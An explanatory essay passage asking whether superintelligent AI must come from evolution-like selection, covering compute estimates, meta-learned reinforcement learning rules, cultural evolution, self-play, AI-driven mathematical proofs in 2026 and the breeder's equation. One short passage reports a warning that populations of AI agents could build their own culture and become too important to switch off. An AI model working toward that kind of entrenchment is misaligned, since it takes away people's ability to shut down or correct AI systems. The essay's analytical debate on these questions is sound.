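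The two totals differ by a factor of 10¹⁵ because they count different things. A bacterium that reads a gene to digest sugar adds to the DNA total, and a worm that wriggles away from a bright light adds to Cotra's. Neither event tests a new brain design. A designed search could presumably skip nearly all of this activity, so both totals may be far higher than the amount of computation it would need. But Cotra's total leaves out the bodies, food and predators that a computer would also have to simulate.

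Hannun would save time by starting the simulation late. Large multicellular animals appeared about 3.5 billion years into Earth's 4.5-billion-year history, and DNA, mutation and a way to exchange genes existed by then. A programmer could supply digital versions of these and let them keep evolving. This would skip more than three-quarters of Earth's history but cut little from Cotra's total, which covers only animals with neurons.

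### Was evolution lucky?

All these figures come from one planet where evolution produced intelligent life. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why this is such weak evidence of how likely intelligent life is to evolve. Suppose that it evolves on only one in a trillion planets that have life. Everyone who asks how intelligence evolved would still live on a planet where it did. They would observe the same thing if it evolved on half of all planets with life.

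Clune's example therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that it would probably do so again. If the odds were one in a trillion, a programmer who reran evolution until it worked would need about 10⁵³ operations on average, rather than Cotra's 10⁴¹.

Shulman and Bostrom suggested looking at lineages other than our own to judge how hard intelligence is to evolve. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they could exist without intelligence also evolving in octopuses, whose line split from ours more than 500 million years ago. If a trait evolved repeatedly in such lineages, it probably wasn't very hard to evolve. Hannun reports that multicellular life arose independently at least 25 times, which suggests that this step was fairly easy. But the merger of two simpler cells that produced the ancestor of all animals and plants seems to have happened only once. The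 biochemist Nick Lane argues that this merger was extremely unlikely and that complex life needed it.

Human-level intelligence has also evolved only once, as far as we know, but this is weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve, because the first species to reach it would always see no others.

Low odds of evolving intelligence would make evolution harder to repeat, but they wouldn't make other methods harder. Engineers can study the brain that evolution produced, however lucky it was. Shulman and Bostrom's point therefore weakens the case for evolving AI, but it doesn't show that any other method would work.

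### Raj's limits on learning

Raj makes an argument that doesn't depend on the history of life. His agents are programs that control a body in an unfamiliar world that nobody describes to them. He proposes that to learn a set of goals efficiently, such an agent must already contain certain pieces of information about the world, which he calls microconcepts. For instance, an agent that can't represent objects it no longer sees might never get good at fetching things from cupboards.

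Goals that require new knowledge of the world require more microconcepts. An agent can find the ones it lacks only by trial and error. Raj concludes that no finite program can learn everything efficiently. He also thinks AI systems are unlikely to rapidly build ever more powerful successors, because each new level would take another slow search.

His estimate of 170 million years comes from an imagined search for an agent that could learn as much in 25 years as an average human does. The search starts from nothing and works as follows:

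1. The finished agent needs C bits of starting information. Raj sets C to 400 million, because estimates of the useful information in the human genome range from 200 to 800 million bits.
2. From any point, some change to R bits produces a better agent. Each generation tests all 2ᴿ possible changes and keeps the best.
3. Testing an agent means letting it learn. The time this takes rises steadily as the agent gains bits, from almost nothing to 25 years.

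The total cost is then

½ × 2ᴿ × (C/R) × 25 years

With R set to 30, the search takes about 13.3 million generations. Each generation has about a billion agents, which learn for 12.5 years on average. The agents' lives add up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years, or 170 million years of elapsed time if a billion agents live at the same time.

The result is very sensitive to R, which Raj chose so that the number of possible changes would match his population of a billion. The number of agent-years needed would fall nearly 700-fold if 20 bits were always enough to find an improvement, and rise nearly 770-fold if it took 40. He gives no evidence from biology or computing for any value of R.

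Testing at human speed accounts for much of the time. If a computer could run 25 years of learning in a day, the same 13.3 million generations would take about 18,000 years.

Raj also assumes that agents reproduce without mixing their genes, and he asks how much more efficient evolution could be if they did mix them. With recombination, the gain in MacKay's model would be about 20,000 bits per generation (the square root of C) instead of 30. About 20,000 generations would be enough, or 250,000 years at human speed. But recombination would help much less if 30 bits must all be right before any of them is useful, as may be the case in Raj's search.

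The most important assumption for AI is that the search starts with no knowledge. AI developers know a lot about the world and about learning, and they train their models on an enormous amount of human writing. Raj excludes this kind of help by definition, so his 170 million years is not an estimate of how long developers would need.

The calculation also assumes that only evolution can supply the missing information. That hypothesis is hard to test because Raj gives no way to identify microconcepts in advance. Whenever an agent learns something efficiently, he could say it must have had the right microconcepts.

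### Engineers in place of evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that people will do the work for artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle most intellectual tasks as well as people can) that natural selection did for the brain. He compares the human genome to the code that engineers write to train a system, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. Evolution plays no part in this account because engineers write the code.

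He points out that engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding generations of machines and keeping the best. People had also designed every well-known learning algorithm at the time, including the Transformer.

His explanation is that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to design. For example, a program that recognises trucks in photographs runs in a fraction of a second, so a search can test it millions of times, and nobody could write down everything involved in recognising a truck. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may have to run for weeks on a supercomputer before anyone can tell how good it is, and it works by fairly simple principles, such as gradient descent, so people can design it themselves.

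A slow test also yields little information. Suppose a developer trains 16 learners for a month, keeps the best and repeats. Each choice provides at most 4 bits, so ten years of this provides at most 480 bits, about as much as 60 characters of text. That is enough to choose settings for an algorithm people have designed, as Byrnes expects developers to do, but not enough to design a complicated one from scratch.

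Byrnes applies his argument to every kind of automated outer loop, including gradient descent. Commenters on his post thought this was too broad, and their best example was the language model GPT-3. Gradient descent had trained it only to predict text, but it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This looks like a learning algorithm that no engineer designed. Byrnes answered that such learning is limited, because a model can't accumulate much new knowledge unless its parameters change. One commenter replied that a model could store new knowledge in an external memory instead, and many of today's agents do keep notes in files.

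GPT-3's ability counts against the need for selection because gradient descent produced it, whoever is right about how far this can go. The information limit that Byrnes relies on is also much tighter for selection than for gradient descent.

Commenters also disputed how much computation the search would take. One thought a fully automated search for a learner was still possible, but that weak progress had raised the likely number of operations from about 10²⁸ to about 10³³. Even the higher figure is one hundred-millionth of Cotra's total for evolution.

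Another reply to Byrnes is that research is a kind of evolution. A commenter suggested adding a row to his comparison that sets genomes evolving over millions of generations against code libraries evolving over thousands of days, as better code replaces worse. Hannun makes a similar point about research papers, in which some network designs and training methods persist and change over the years.

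This describes much AI research reasonably well. Researchers try many designs, compare them on benchmarks and copy the ones that score best, often without knowing why one network is more accurate than another. To that extent, their work also fits Raj's definition of evolutionary change, since they can't predict a change's benefit before testing it.

If trying things and keeping what works counts as evolution, then bicycles and vaccines evolved too, and "superintelligence requires evolution" means little more than "superintelligence requires research", which hardly anyone denies. This broad definition also makes the claim impossible to refute. If a mathematician derived a superb learning algorithm on paper and it worked the first time, a defender could still say that she had varied and selected ideas in her head.

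The claim that a superintelligent learning algorithm has to be found by evolution has content only if it rules something out. Language models already propose much better changes to programs than random mutation does, which counts against one version of the claim, that researchers' ideas are no better than random changes. Another version, that many rival groups will find better algorithms than one group with the same total resources, may well be true, but it is about how to organise research and doesn't imply that anyone has to breed AI systems.

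### Learning rules that nobody wrote

Researchers have also automated the search for learning algorithms, sometimes with selection and sometimes with gradients.

Selection copies the learning algorithms that train the best networks. Gradient descent can also improve a learning algorithm, by calculating how a change in the algorithm would affect the network it trains. In the earlier example of a one-parameter network, the parameter is 2 and its ideal value is 3. If the learning rate is η, one step of gradient descent moves the parameter to 2 + 2η and leaves an error of (1 − 2η)². At a learning rate of 0.1, this error is 0.64 and its slope with respect to η is −3.2. The negative slope means that a slightly higher learning rate would have left a smaller error, so the outer loop raises the rate without training a second network for comparison.

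For a real learning algorithm, the outer loop has to trace such effects through many updates of a large network. Clune describes the computation and memory this requires as major obstacles. Selection avoids them because it needs only the final score.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used selection to search for learning algorithms in *AutoML-Zero*. Their programs started with only basic mathematical operations, and evolution turned them into small neural networks that learned by gradient descent. When the search continued on small photographs, the best programs acquired techniques that researchers already knew, such as averaging a network's parameters over time. When there was little training data, the search found something like dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't just memorise the data. Selection can therefore discover learning algorithms,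 though these were small and mostly familiar.

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) also used selection, but only to find a loss function, the formula for the error that a learner tries to reduce. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects each prediction using the next one. A commenter cited this to Byrnes as a case of evolution inventing a learning algorithm.

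Byrnes replied that by his calculation the formula contained at most 104 bits of information, while thousands of lines of human code did everything else. The researchers had also made sure that the search could express known algorithms. Selection did have little to find, but when the search started from DQN, a well-known algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, it found two variants that also worked well on new tasks and resembled improvements people had recently proposed.

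*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) used an evolution strategy to find part of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers then studied the result and wrote a short formula that captured its main idea, so the final algorithm came partly from the search and partly from people.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used gradients instead of evolution to search for a learning rule. The rule was a neural network that determined what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. Training produced a substitute for the estimates of future reward that human-designed algorithms use. The researchers trained the rule only on toy problems, but agents that used it could also learn to play Atari games reasonably well.

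Five years later, the same approach produced a much stronger rule. In 2021, Byrnes knew of no automatically designed learning algorithm that had reached the state of the art. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) claimed to have found one, which they called DiscoRL. Some of the predictions it taught agents to make had no counterpart in earlier algorithms. These predictions anticipated events such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices would be.

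Gaspard (2026) explains the method in *GREMLIN* and tests a small version of it. A "teacher" network reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and sets targets for it, and the agent's parameters move towards those targets. The outer loop calculates how each of the teacher's parameters affected the agent's later rewards, then adjusts those parameters to increase the rewards. In Gaspard's version, 32 agents learned at a time, and new ones replaced them after lifetimes of random length, regardless of performance, so there was no selection within the population.

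This result poses a problem for Raj's view. The outer loop estimates the benefit of each change before making it, so the search wasn't evolutionary by his definition, yet it found a better way to learn. He could answer that people had supplied the necessary microconcepts when they designed the teacher network and the 103 games used to train the strongest version of DiscoRL.

Gaspard tried replacing the human-designed games with 16 games generated from random neural networks. After about 225 million training steps, the teacher did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. But it beat DQN on only one of the 26, which was not one of the six designed by people. In the lunar lander game, for example, its agents averaged 47 points, compared with −185 for the untrained teacher and 188 for DQN.

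Even the strongest DiscoRL rule beat DQN on only two of the six human-designed games. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than the ones DiscoRL trained with and had far less time to learn, so a state-of-the-art rule may be mediocre under different conditions.

These experiments don't show whether selection or gradients would find the better rule with equal resources, because they used different tasks and budgets. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a severe lack of direct comparisons between the methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*. Gaspard's disappointing scores are also hard to interpret. The random games may have been too narrow, or the single run may have been too short, since one version of DiscoRL trained for about 150 times as many steps before it reached its best result.

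## Can knowledge that nobody has yet come only from a population?

Even the best learning algorithm needs something to learn from. Language models learned mostly from text that people had written, so a model that had learned everything in that text would need another source to learn anything new. On one view, only a population can be that source.

*Limits to Learning* makes this case by drawing on Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who explains the success of our species mainly by accumulated culture. The argument has four steps:

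1. A person alone is hardly more intelligent than a chimpanzee. People do better because they have a strong instinct to imitate, so they can pick up language, counting and tools that earlier generations worked out.
2. Imitation is fast. Language models do something similar when they train on human text.
3. A learner that has absorbed what others know has nothing left to imitate. It then has to try things out in the real world, where most new ideas fail.
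4. One agent can't try enough of them. A culture advances because many agents try, and the next generation copies the few that succeed.

According to the essay, cultural evolution is faster than biological evolution but no faster than a single brain's learning, so a population's advantage is that it can get further than one brain can.

According to *Limits to Learning*, a machine could be more intelligent than a person but probably could not become superintelligent alone, because more data soon helps more than a better brain does. The paper illustrates this with a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having all the research papers of the next fifty years. It warns that groups of AI agents running part of the economy could develop their own culture, advance it faster as they multiplied, and become too important to switch off.

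Some evidence supports the first step. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from a demonstration. However, chimpanzees raised among people have never learned anything close to a full human language. The essay's explanation is that they have a weaker urge to imitate, but a difference in the brain's ability to learn would explain it equally well.

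A commenter objected that some people are much better than others at learning and reusing what they copy. The author answered that even John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, didn't cure his own cancer or put wheels on his suitcase. That is a fair point about a person, who has one body and one lifetime. But an AI developer can collect the experience of thousands of copies of an AI and train one model on all of it, so a single AI need not have the same limits as a single person.

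### Evidence from human groups

Henrich published a model of the effect of population size in 2004. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, so now and then a learner surpasses the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is 7 and β is 1, a population of 100 loses about 1.8 units of skill per generation, while one of 10,000 gains about 2.8. Skill stays level at a population of about 616. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost bone tools and fishing after rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago.

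Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found a similar pattern when they compared ten island societies in the Pacific. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools for gathering food from the sea, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tools, which fits a logarithmic effect better than a proportional one. These comparisons can't rule out other causes, such as differences between the islands.

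Two experiments tested whether people develop better skills when they can learn from more people. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and players could see how well other members' designs had worked. Larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated of the two skills and improved their tools more often. Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2014) had ten successive "generations" of people learn to use image-editing software. Performance improved from one generation to the next when people could study the work of five predecessors, but not when they could study only one.

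Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result with paper planes. Their 543 participants either could learn from one, two or four people in the previous generation or practised alone. Among those with predecessors, planes flew further over the generations only when each participant had just one. People who practised alone improved by about as much. Participants with more predecessors had better planes to copy, but the variety may have overloaded their memory, so they failed to pick out the best. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reviewed the archaeological and anthropological evidence and also denied that population size explains past changes in cultural complexity.

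So larger groups can help, but only if their members can recognise good work and remember it. How the members are connected also matters. Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of six search for remedies by combining ingredients. Groups split into two halves that only occasionally exchanged members did better than groups in which everyone could see each other's results, because the halves explored different paths and could later combine what they found.

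Part of Henrich's explanation doesn't apply to software, because people lose skills by copying imperfectly, whereas a computer can copy a file exactly. With no copying loss (α = 0), his formula gives progress at any population size, even one. More learners would still speed up progress, but going from 100 to 10,000 would add only 4.6β per generation.

### A continuing supply of problems

Two papers from 2024 argue that AI needs an endless source of novelty, but they tie that source less closely to human history. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable.

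Suppose the observer has seen everything the system produced up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. The output is novel if, for every T, there is a later output that is harder to predict. A ticking clock isn't novel, because its ticks never become harder to predict. The output is learnable if seeing more of the system's history makes the output at T easier to predict. This rules out television static, since watching it for longer doesn't improve the predictions.

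Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must keep making discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from, which it can't do by training on a fixed dataset. They suggest four ways to get there: reinforcement learning, self-improvement, the automatic generation of new tasks, and evolutionary algorithms. Only evolutionary algorithms necessarily involve selection. One of their examples of an open-ended system, though only within Go, is AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

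In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) treat populations as more important. They think the bottleneck in AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating it. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it settles into a routine, sees nothing new and stops learning.

Other agents can prevent this stagnation by changing the world in which each agent learns. As cheetahs get faster, gazelles have to get faster too, which creates a new problem for the cheetahs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call the effect compounding innovation, because each agent's attempt to use what it already knows creates something new for the others to learn. The sources they describe include competition for resources, arms races, imitation and language.

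Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also point out that each source has limits. In a game with one winner and one loser, skilled play narrows to a few strategies, so an arms race stops producing anything new. Imitation can even reduce innovation, because if trying new things is hard or risky, agents do better by copying others, and eventually there is little new to copy. The researchers think combining these sources is more likely to work, but they acknowledge that multi-agent systems had not yet achieved compounding innovation.

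Some of these forces involve selection. In one experiment they describe, the number of agents of each type rose or fell with the rewards that type earned. But an arms race needs only two learners that adapt to each other, and neither has to be copied or replaced. In both papers, a system must keep meeting problems it can learn from, and selection is one way to produce them.

### One learner and its own games

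AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go without human games. It started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. Gradient descent then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

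AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing 1,000 games a year 4,900 years. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by 100 games to 0. It had passed everything people had learned about Go over thousands of years, with nobody to imitate and no culture around it.

AlphaGo Zero did include a small element of selection. A newly trained network took over generating games from the current one only if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 test games. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, had no such test and continually updated a single network. It won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Superhuman play evidently didn't depend on the test, though the programs differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the test was useless.

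*Limits to Learning* accepts that AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience in days, but argues that Go is a special case. People designed the game and a computer can simulate it perfectly, so self-play could supply almost unlimited data. This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the argument for populations. If one learner can surpass human culture wherever it can generate enough data, then it needs data elsewhere too, and a population is only one possible way to get it.

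Self-play does leave weaknesses that other agents can find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program that had also learned by self-play. These programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, even though it could beat any human professional in normal play. AlphaStar's developers dealt with such weaknesses by training it to play the computer game StarCraft II against several groups of opponents. Varied opponents can therefore teach a learner things that its own copies don't. This doesn't require breeding, because the learner improves through gradient descent and somebody only has to keep the opponents different.

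### Problems a computer can check

Mathematics is a harder test than Go because people haven't already specified all the possible moves. The proof checker Lean can still reliably check proofs, so a model can attempt theorems and learn from the results by reinforcement learning.

DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million formal statements in this way. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. For the hardest problems, it generated many variations of each one and trained on those first, so the learner supplied some of its own new problems.

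The results of 2026 went far beyond competition questions. In August, Anthropic reported progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that about 42 per cent of them do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven share to more than 66 per cent, using more than 600 initial ideas and about sixty subagents (agents that another agent starts).

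On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on with Claude for about six weeks. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that several independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, which checks formal proofs, confirmed it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". He doesn't yet fully understand the proof, which The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* puts at 17 million lines of code.

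In October, OpenAI said that one of its models had solved the first part of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted the proof in November after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

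These results are evidence against the idea that a system stops gaining knowledge once it has nobody left to imitate. They don't show that an individual can make discoveries independently of its culture, because the models had access to the work of generations of mathematicians. *Limits to Learning* argues that Einstein recombined existing ideas, and the same argument could also apply to the models. But if recombining ideas is enough to solve problems that mathematicians have been unable to solve since 1859, a single learner can still discover a great deal within this limit.

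Reinforcement learning may not fully explain the results, since the models were also trained on an enormous amount of mathematics and people chose the questions. A proof checker can verify an answer but cannot identify which new questions are worth asking, so these systems did not necessarily have the endless supply of new problems that Hughes and colleagues consider essential.

### Ten thousand agents

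The largest group effort with a published account was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether, under these equations, a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, each a claim to be proved. Versions A and B claim that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D claim that a fluid can break down under a smooth outside force.

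According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), researchers launched groups of agents running an unreleased model on 1 September, after hearing rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Agents could message others in their group, and different groups worked on different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction.

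The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received findings from other groups reached a proof of versions C and D about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

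The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The key strategy came from outside the swarm. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already combined infinitely many smooth solutions, or layers, to make related equations break down, but the force this required was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work and found a way to make the force smooth. The rumors also helped by suggesting that a solution was within reach.

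The proof has passed Lean's checks, but mathematicians haven't finished reviewing it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't match the 166-page written one. For example, the written proof limits the size of one quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and OpenAI told reporters that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

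The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, said on 11 September that it "has apparently been settled". Its rules require publication in a refereed journal and a two-year wait before it can consider a prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing a later BBC News report, said people had still not verified this proof with as much confidence as the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have since claimed a breakdown with no outside force, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.

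### One learner or a population?

Lo and Zhao write that the Navier–Stokes search "resembles evolution". This is true of the ideas, since Codex copied some ideas to more groups than it did others.

The models didn't improve through evolutionary selection. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent was copied more often because it had performed better. When a newer model replaced the old one partway through, the improvement came from further training, not from competition between the agents. People did some of the selecting when they decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

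The agents seem mostly to have been a way to do one very long search quickly. A single agent could in principle follow the same process if it could take reliable notes, try many approaches and return to the best ones. Writing 100 tokens per second, it would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Dividing the work among 10,000 agents reduced the time to days.

But a group of copies may be less varied than its size suggests. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the right idea. With 1,000 such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If the copies think so alike that they try only ten distinct approaches, the chance is about 1 per cent. This is a good reason to give groups different versions of a problem and let them work separately for a while, as OpenAI did. The divided groups that did best in Derex and Boyd's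 experiment had a similar arrangement.

We can't tell how much the exchange of findings contributed, because OpenAI reported no comparison with isolated agents or with groups that shared everything from the start. The smaller experiments on evolutionary search suggest that building on earlier attempts helps, but that using scores to choose which attempts to build on often makes little difference. We would need a similar test here, with the same model and number of tokens, to know whether selection among ideas was necessary.

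### When each attempt takes a laboratory

A learner can test millions of ideas about games and proofs inside a computer. Most knowledge about medicines, materials and people doesn't come this way, because a computer can simulate a process accurately only if somebody already knows the relevant laws and has enough computing power to apply them.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two narrow slits forms a pattern of bright and dark bands. They say that a system trained on all human knowledge from before the experiment could not have predicted the outcome. That seems too strong, since Thomas Young, who demonstrated such patterns around 1800, already suspected that light was a wave. A good enough reasoner could have worked out what waves and particles would each do, but somebody still had to run the experiment to find out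 which description of light was right.

Better reasoning can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, sometimes drastically, but not to zero. *Limits to Learning* adds that experiments are getting more expensive. Physicists once made discoveries in their back yards, and now they build machines that cost billions of dollars.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available AI agents broad research topics but none of their own ideas. In five areas of theory, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs faster than the researchers could review them. In a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, the agents could only propose experiments that nobody had yet carried out.

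If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a laboratory experiment lasting a week, one laboratory would have needed about 94,000 years, and 10,000 laboratories would have needed a little over nine. The extra laboratories help whether 10,000 competing agents run them or one learner does. They help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Twenty one-year trials that must run one after another take twenty years, no matter how many AI systems there are.

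Slow experiments also make selection less attractive than learning. If a chemist tests eight catalysts, selection uses the results only to keep the best one. A learner can also use the yields and by-products of the other seven to decide what to test next, which matters far more when each test takes a week than when it takes a fraction of a second.

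## What makes selection among AI systems effective or ineffective?

Selection uses little of what each test could teach, yet plant breeders have achieved a great deal with it. In 1896, breeders in Illinois began choosing the corn with the oiliest kernels and growing the next crop from its seeds. By 2004, the average oil content had risen from 4.7 to 22.1 per cent, far outside the range of the original plants. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* uses this experiment to explain the breeder's equation, which predicts how much one generation of selection will change a population:

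R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents are above the population's average, and R is how far their offspring are above it. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that the offspring inherit, or R/S. In 1897, the average oil content was 4.78 per cent. The 24 chosen parents averaged 5.2 per cent and their offspring 5.1, so S was 0.42, R was 0.32 and the heritability was about 0.76. Walsh (2016) points out that if heritability is close to zero, R is too, no matter how strict the selection.

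### Luck on the test

Heritability can be below 1 even when a developer copies programs exactly, because the best-scoring programs usually got part of their scores by luck, which doesn't carry over to their copies.

Suppose a developer tests a large population of coding agents and keeps the best tenth. The agents' true success rates average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If each agent attempts 60 tasks, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, which hides most of the real differences. The table shows the effect of longer tests.

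| Tasks per agent | Heritability | Selected agents' lead on the test (S) | Their copies' lead on a new test (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.09 | 11.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 200 | 0.24 | 7.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

Selecting with the least reliable test produces the highest scores but the smallest real gain. A developer who reported the winners' scores without retesting them would claim nearly 12 points of progress when the real gain was only one point.

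The short test can still be the better choice. Going from 60 to 200 tasks requires 3.3 times as much testing but multiplies the gain per generation by only 1.7, so if testing is the only expense, running more generations with the short test produces a larger total gain. If each agent takes a week to train, a longer test is probably worthwhile.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The system tested these agents in stages. Agents that passed a first check on 10 SWE-bench tasks attempted 50 more. An agent went on to 200 tasks only if it had solved more than 40 per cent and ranked among the top two in the archive.

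Livestock breeders use a version of the equation that also includes time. *The Breeder’s Equation and Selection Response* gives it as

R = i × r × σ / L

Here R is the response per year. The intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the selected parents are above average. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between an animal's estimated and true genetic merit, σ is the spread of true merit, and L is the length of a generation in years.

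The formula shows how much a developer gains from a bigger population. The best of 10 variants is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so making a hundred times as many variants only roughly doubles the gain. Doubling the spread of true merit or halving the length of a generation would have the same effect without any extra variants.

But some of the variants have to be improvements. The formula works for corn because about as many plants are above average as below, whereas nearly all random edits to a program make it worse.

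### Copying mistakes

Heritability also falls when copying is unreliable, as it can be when an agent rewrites its own code or a new model learns from an old one's output. Suppose an improved agent produces two rewritten versions in each generation, and each has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the improvement. On average, 0.8 of these descendants keep it, so the improvement will die out even if selection always favors it. With three versions, the average is 1.2, and the improvement can spread.

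The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a general form of this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. Suppose a variant leaves *a* copies for every one that its rivals leave, and it has *n* parts that all have to be right. If each part has a probability *u* of being wrong in a copy, the variant persists only if

a(1 − u)ⁿ > 1

Selection can preserve small improvements to large systems only if copying is very accurate. A variant with 1,000 parts that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals can tolerate about one mistake per 1,440 parts copied. If it leaves only 10 per cent more copies, it can tolerate about one per 10,500. At higher error rates, copying mistakes destroy the improvement faster than selection can restore it.

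In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that, for a similar reason, companies hardly evolve. Companies differ, and bankruptcy removes some of them, but a successful company can't clone itself, and its new divisions may lack whatever made it successful. He thinks the average company is little more efficient than one from 50 years ago, apart from the benefits of new technology. He says this may change as software takes over more of what companies do, since software can be copied exactly.

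Developers can avoid the error threshold by keeping the improved agent in storage. A bad copy then wastes only one test, and they can try again. They can still lose the improvement if each new version overwrites the last, or if a noisy test leads them to delete the better of two versions.

### Learning can show selection where to go

Selection works best when small changes bring small gains, because it can then build on partial success. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation shows how selection can struggle when partial success brings no benefit.

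Their organisms have a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations is useful. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection has nothing to favor until some organism gets all 20 right by chance. With 1,000 organisms per generation, this would take about 1,000 generations on average. Even then, mating would probably break up the combination in the next generation.

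Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn. Each gene could make a connection present, make it absent, or leave it undecided. During its life, an organism tried random settings for its undecided connections and stopped if it found the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more offspring it had. They inherited its genes but not the settings it had learned.

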